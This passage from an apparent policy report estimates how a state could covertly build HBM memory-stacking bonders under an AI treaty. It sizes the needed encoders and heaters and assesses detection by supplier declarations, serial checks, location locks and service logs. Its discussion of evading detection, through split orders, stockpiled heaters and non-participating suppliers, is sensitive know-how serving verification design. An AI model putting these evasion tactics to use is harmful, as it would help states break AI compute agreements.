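Pakistan also had a weak industrial base, so refusing it a part could delay it for some time. Chinese firms probably need less outside help with a thermocompression bonder than Pakistan needed with inverters. Even with the advantages of the nuclear case, Britain allowed the first inverters to be exported, and American investigators caught Cheng only after hundreds of sensors had reached Iran.

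## Worked estimate for a hidden memory-stacking line

Suppose a state that has signed an AI agreement secretly sets up a line to stack the memory for 100,000 accelerators a year. Eleven slow bonders could do the work, even if half of the finished stacks were faulty. These bonders would contain about 110 encoders, less than 0.1 percent of what Renishaw alone probably sells in a year, so inspectors who watched encoder sales would probably miss the line. They would have a better chance of finding it by watching sales of bonding heaters, unless the state had stocked up on heaters beforehand.

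### Sizing the line

Each accelerator in this scenario has eight stacks of twelve DRAM dies, and each die takes one bond:

100,000 × 8 × 12 = 9.6 million bonds a year

A bonder that makes 300 bonds an hour and runs 6,000 hours a year makes 1.8 million bonds annually, so the state needs 5.3 bonders, or six in practice. If half of the stacks fail, the state has to make twice as many and needs eleven bonders.

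| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators a year | 100,000 | Assumption |
| Stacks per accelerator | 8 | Assumption |
| Dies per stack | 12 | Stacks that SK hynix already produces |
| Bonds per machine per hour | 300 | Low end of Kulicke & Soffa's typical range in 2014 |
| Working hours a year | 6,000 | Assumption; Besi's 95 percent uptime would give about 8,300 |
| Share of good stacks | All or half | Assumption |
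| Measured axes per bonder | 10 | Assumption; some packaging machines have up to 20 readheads |

A rate of 300 bonds an hour is very low for a modern machine, as Besi specifies up to 1,000. *TCB Process Options to Achieve the Lowest Cost* (2016), a set of slides from Kulicke & Soffa, describes a process that took 6.9 seconds per die, or about 1,000 dies an hour with two heads. Applying flux to the substrate instead of dipping each die cut this to 4.8 seconds, or about 1,500 an hour. The table shows how throughput changes the size of the line, assuming 6,000 working hours a year.

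| Bonds per machine per hour | Basis | Bonders if all stacks are good | Bonders if half are good | Encoders if half are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | Two heads slowed by the Tsinghua encoder | 9 | 18 | 180 |
| 300 | Scenario | 6 | 11 | 110 |
| 500 | Low end of SemiAnalysis's range | 4 | 7 | 70 |
| 1,000 | Besi's maximum | 2 | 4 | 40 |
| 1,500 | Kulicke & Soffa's faster process | 2 | 3 | 30 |

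A state that builds good bonders needs fewer of them, so it buys fewer parts and is harder to catch. The half-yield assumption is also pessimistic, because with twelve placements per stack it means that only 94.4 percent of placements succeed.

The memory dies might be harder to hide than the bonders. About 450 dies the size of SK hynix's HBM4 fit on a 300-millimetre wafer, so the line would use about 21,000 wafers a year, or 43,000 at half yield, before counting faulty dies. A working memory fab would have to supply them.

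Even a much smaller line could make enough memory to break an agreement. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets owners keep unmonitored clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents (an H100 is an Nvidia accelerator from 2022). Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years for a training run at the treaty's limit. At the same efficiency, 100,000 H100s would need less than three hours. Even 1,000 accelerators would be a serious violation, and one slow bonder could stack their memory in two weeks.

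A state that wanted only a few thousand accelerators might find it easier to hide existing ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, leaving 4.5 million untraced.

### The line's share of world sales

At the earlier assumed price of £500 to £1,000 each, 110 encoders would cost £55,000 to £110,000. They would make up 0.02 to 0.04 percent of Renishaw's estimated annual output of 260,000 to 520,000 encoders, and a smaller share of world sales. With twenty encoders per bonder instead of ten, they would still make up less than 0.1 percent of Renishaw's output.

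Orders for whole bonders stand out much more than orders for the encoders. MarketPublishers, which sells market research, puts 2024 sales of thermocompression bonders for HBM at 152 machines, at an average price of about $1.2 million. These figures come from a sales flyer, so they are only a rough guide, but the price is close to SemiAnalysis's $1.25 million. Eleven bonders would be 7 percent of the 2024 total, or 3 percent of the roughly 370 a year estimated for 2025. Even 3 percent is at least 70 times the encoders' share of Renishaw's output.

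A known memory maker could still order eleven bonders without surprising anyone. In 2025, TrendForce cited a report that Micron had ordered about 50 from Hanmi. An order for eleven from a company with no memory business would look odd.

### The chance of recognising an order

Suppose a supplier or inspector recognises each disguised order with probability p, and the result for one order doesn't affect the others. The chance of catching at least one of n orders is then

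P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the state splits its encoders into ten orders and each order has a 2 percent chance of being recognized, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18 percent. If it places five orders for a distinctive heater and each has a 50 percent chance of being recognized, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97 percent.

Both recognition rates are assumptions, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones. A rate of 50 percent is plausible only if the heater's maker sees a drawing with vacuum grooves and a requirement for very fast heating. A buyer who ordered plain plates and cut the grooves itself might reduce the rate to 10 percent, which would lower the chance of catching at least one of the five orders to 41 percent.

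The formula also overstates the chance of detection, because orders from one buyer are not independent. A salesperson who believes the buyer's story the first time will probably believe it again. In the worst case, five heater orders are no more likely to lead to detection than one, and the chance stays at 50 percent. The encoder buyer can get a similar result by ordering all 110 encoders at once, although a larger order may attract more attention.

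### False alarms

Suppose suppliers handle 50,000 lawful encoder orders a year and their screening wrongly flags 2 percent of them, producing 1,000 false alarms. Each of the ten disguised orders also has a 2 percent chance of being flagged, which adds 0.2 real alarms on average, so only about one alarm in 5,000 would be real. About one in 5,000 of all orders is disguised, so inspectors would do just as well by picking orders at random.

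Heaters are much more promising. If there were 500 lawful heater orders a year (another assumption) and screening wrongly flagged 2 percent, inspectors would get ten false alarms a year. Five disguised orders, each with a 50 percent chance of being flagged, would add an average of 2.5 real alarms. One alarm in five would then be real, and a small team could investigate them all.

A thousand encoder alarms would be a heavy load for existing agencies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* counts 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year. In these checks, officials investigate a buyer before a shipment or visit afterwards to see how it uses the goods. The encoder alarms alone would take up more than half of that capacity. The bureau's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) reports that each enforcement agent already handles an average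 of 26 cases and 19 leads. At that caseload, the bureau would need 38 agents for encoders if every alarm became a case that stayed open for a year. The bureau gave these caseload figures while asking for more money, so it had reason to emphasize the strain.

Capacity in China is far smaller. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) found that the bureau approved 174 checks on past shipments to China and Hong Kong in the 2024 fiscal year. At that rate, checking 1,000 alarms would take nearly six years. American firms made about 1.8 million exports there that year, so the bureau selected about one in 10,000 for a check. Many of those exports were harmless goods, so the bureau probably checks a larger share of sensitive goods. But if it selected one in 10,000 exports at random, it would have a 0.1 percent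 chance of checking at least one of ten disguised orders.

The auditors also found that 99 of the 642 checks the bureau approved for China and Hong Kong over five years were still open in its records, including 23 that nobody had carried out. In 13 cases with unsatisfactory results, staff had not put the Chinese parties on the watch list. Managers learned of the overdue checks only from the audit, partly because their software doesn't send reminders. A system for monitoring bonder parts would need people both to raise alarms and to follow them up.

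Careful targeting helps checks find problems. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements* reports that slightly under a third of the cases the State Department's programme for checking arms exports closed in 2025 had unfavourable results. That is far above the 2 percent assumed for encoders, but weapons have fewer lawful buyers than encoders.

### How much longer would verification work?

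Watching parts is useful only if it extends the time before the state can build bonders without anyone noticing. For each part, the state can wait for a good enough domestic substitute or find a foreign supply that inspectors don't see. It will use whichever comes first:

Aᵢ = the earlier of Dᵢ and Uᵢ

Aᵢ is the date at which part i becomes available, Dᵢ is the date of the domestic substitute and Uᵢ is the date of the unseen supply. A bonder needs all its parts, so the slowest one sets the date. The added life of verification is

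L = latest Aᵢ − B

B is the date when the state could build the bonder if it could buy every part freely. If the result is negative, L is zero. A supply can count as unseen if inspectors have less than a 50% chance of noticing it, as with the ten encoder orders.

The table gives an example with invented dates, counted in years from the start of an agreement. In it, the state could otherwise build its bonder in year 2.

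| Part | Domestic substitute | Unseen supply | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoders | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Motors and stages | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Cameras | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Heaters | 3 | 5 | 3 |

The heaters arrive in year 3, a year after the state could otherwise have finished the bonder, so monitoring them adds a one-year delay. Monitoring the other parts adds no delay because the state has them before year 2. The domestic encoder takes the longest to develop, but this adds no delay when the state can secretly buy foreign ones.

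Better monitoring of encoders would also add nothing unless it pushed their unseen supply back from year 1 to beyond year 3, because the state would be waiting for heaters until then. Delaying it beyond year 4 would have no further effect because the domestic encoder would be ready. A government with a limited budget should therefore start with the part that takes the state longest to obtain.

The starting date B matters just as much. According to the company text in Photonics Online (2025), PrecisioNext already offers a thermocompression bonder for HBM and claims to support customers through to mass production. If that bonder works as advertised, B is year 0 and the heaters in the example add three years instead of one. But a country whose factories already make bonders probably has a stock of heaters too. A secret programme there could also hide its heater orders among ordinary ones.

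### Stockpiles and spares

Stockpiling could eliminate the year of added life in the example. If the state bought its heaters before the agreement began, it would have an unseen supply by year 0, and the last parts to arrive would be the encoders and motors, in year 1. If inspectors thought there was an even chance that the state had done this, they should expect the heaters to add half a year.

A stockpile for several years would be small. At half yield the line makes 19.2 million bonds a year, or 96 million in five years. If heaters last 460,000 bonds, as in Watlow's severe test, the line would wear out about 210 in that time. If they last ten times as long, the 22 heaters installed at the start would be just enough for all five years. The state would know from its own tests how long the heaters last, but inspectors might not.

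Chinese chipmakers appear to have stocked up on much larger machines. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, found that these chipmakers nearly tripled their orders for one of ASML's less advanced immersion machines between 2023 and 2024, after the Dutch government restricted three better models.

An agreement could reduce the problem by asking heater makers for several years of past sales records and asking buyers to account for their purchases. Even an honest factory could report that many heaters had worn out, so inspectors would need it to keep the broken ones. Encoders and cameras last much longer than heaters, so a claim that dozens had failed at once would be more suspicious.

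### Stripped machines and outside suppliers

Six old packaging machines with twenty readheads each would provide enough encoders for the whole line. Instead of building bonders, a state could also move existing ones to a secret site. ASMPT's *FIREBIRD TCB* advertises more than 250 bonders of that model in mass production. The state would need fewer than one in twenty of them, but that many would have to be in its territory.

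Inspectors have a good chance of noticing missing bonders. Suppose a country declares 250 bonders and secretly moves 11 of them. If inspectors check 50 of the 250 at random and the owner can't put substitutes in place of the missing ones, they have a 92 percent chance of finding at least one missing. That is higher than the 18 percent chance of catching the encoder orders, and it doesn't require anyone to see through a cover story.

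The draft treaty requires owners of AI chips to treat broken and surplus chips as working ones until officials certify their destruction, and to get permission before salvaging or reselling components. The same rule would suit bonders, because a state could then not simply report that it had scrapped eleven machines.

A supplier outside the agreement can weaken detection out of proportion to its market share. Suppose four equally large firms make suitable heaters and one doesn't take part. If a buyer spread five orders among them at random, each order would have a 37.5 percent chance of being recognized, and inspectors would still have a 90 percent chance of catching at least one. If the buyer knew which firm was outside and sent it all five orders, that chance would fall to zero. Brokers in third countries can have a similar effect even when the manufacturer takes part, as C4ADS found with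 machine tools.

South Korea would be especially important because it makes both heaters and most HBM bonders. TrendForce also relayed a report that Chinese memory firms are increasingly interested in Hanmi's machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security admits in its annual report that American and allied controls still differ in places, and calls this a particular concern for chipmaking equipment and components.

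### Supplier declarations

The cheapest way to monitor parts is for suppliers to declare who bought them. The draft treaty already includes similar reporting rules for large clusters of AI chips. Governments must update a register every 90 days, with serial numbers where available, and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Heater makers could report the buyer, quantity and intended machine, and inspectors could compare their reports with the buyers', as the UN planned for Iraq.

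Requiring a licence for every encoder would be much more work. Britain issued 10,416 standard individual export licences in 2025, according to the UK government's *Strategic export controls commentary*, so 50,000 encoder orders would be nearly five times as many. The United States processed about 30,500 licence applications of all kinds that year and took 62 days on average. A bonder maker that had to wait two months for each encoder would have good reason to try a Chinese one. A quarterly report after the sale would not cause this delay.

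Declarations don't show what happens to parts after an honest sale. Xinyichang may have bought 2,000 to 4,000 encoders in 2024, and 110 of them could go to a secret line without changing the declaration.

### Serial numbers and visits

Inspectors could look for such a diversion by choosing serial numbers at random and asking to see the encoders. If 110 of a customer's 2,000 encoders were missing, a check of 50 would have a 94 percent chance of including at least one of them. If 110 of 4,000 were missing, the chance would be 75 percent. Both chances are far higher than screening orders would give.

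But most of the encoders would by then be inside machines at the plants of Xinyichang's customers, so fifty checks might mean dozens of visits. Fifty visits would be more than a quarter of the number of American checks approved for all of China and Hong Kong in 2024. The customer could also claim that a few missing encoders had broken. Visits would work better for heaters and complete hybrid-bonding encoder assemblies, which have fewer buyers.

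The Select Committee proposes giving some of this work to suppliers. For chipmaking tools that remain legal to sell to China, it wants toolmakers to sell only to the final user, notify the government of exports and routinely inspect the fabs that use their machines. For important components, it recommends restricting exports instead and updating the list every year.

### Software activation

Some machine-tool makers already stop their products from working after an unauthorised move. Mazak, a Japanese firm, had begun fitting relocation detectors to all its new machines by December 2007, according to American Machinist's *Yamazaki initiative supports social responsibility and export compliance* (2007). After a move, the machine won't run until Mazak supplies a unique code, according to American Machinist's *Mazak Makes a Stand on Export Control Compliance*. The head of Mazak's American business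 expected some customers to be reluctant to buy machines with the detectors.

DMG MORI's *Export control* describes a stricter procedure. An employee registers the location where the customer will install the machine, then a colleague visits and takes a second GPS reading. The machine will start only if the two match. The Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association's *For Users of Machine Tools made in Japan* (2024) warns owners about similar devices and asks them to contact the supplier before reselling a machine. The Select Committee has recommended location tracking for suitable chipmaking tools.

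Bonder makers could do the same, since a bonder already has a computer that controls all its movements. This would make it harder to move whole bonders to a secret site, but it would do little to protect their parts. A simple encoder sends out waves or pulses and a heater is a piece of ceramic with a wire in it, so neither has any software to lock. A state could remove these parts from a locked bonder and connect them to its own controller.

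### Service records

Service records could show how much a declared bonder has been used. Besi's machine records process data and can track individual components, and Kulicke & Soffa's slides describe using machine logs to find out why output fell short. An inspector could compare the number of bonds in a log with the number of stacks the factory declared. If a factory logged 24 million bonds but declared one million 12-high stacks, which account for 12 million bonds, it would have to explain the other 12 million. Some of those would come from failed stacks, and the factory could show the scrap.

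The owner might alter the logs, so inspectors would want a second source. They could use heater purchases, but only as a rough check while estimates of heater life vary by a factor of ten. It would be better to have a supplier's engineer replace the heaters and read the counter on each visit.

The MATCH Act could remove those engineers. The U.S. House bill, as introduced, would require officials to refuse licences for servicing equipment at covered Chinese facilities, and ChinaTalk considers the servicing clause critical. The Trump administration also favours tighter controls in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, including on the subsystems of chipmaking tools. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security planned to carry out the plan's export provisions by the end of September 2026.

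No foreign engineer would service a home-built bonder, so inspectors could learn about its use only from its owner, the wafers that went in and the stacks that came out, or the heaters it wore out.
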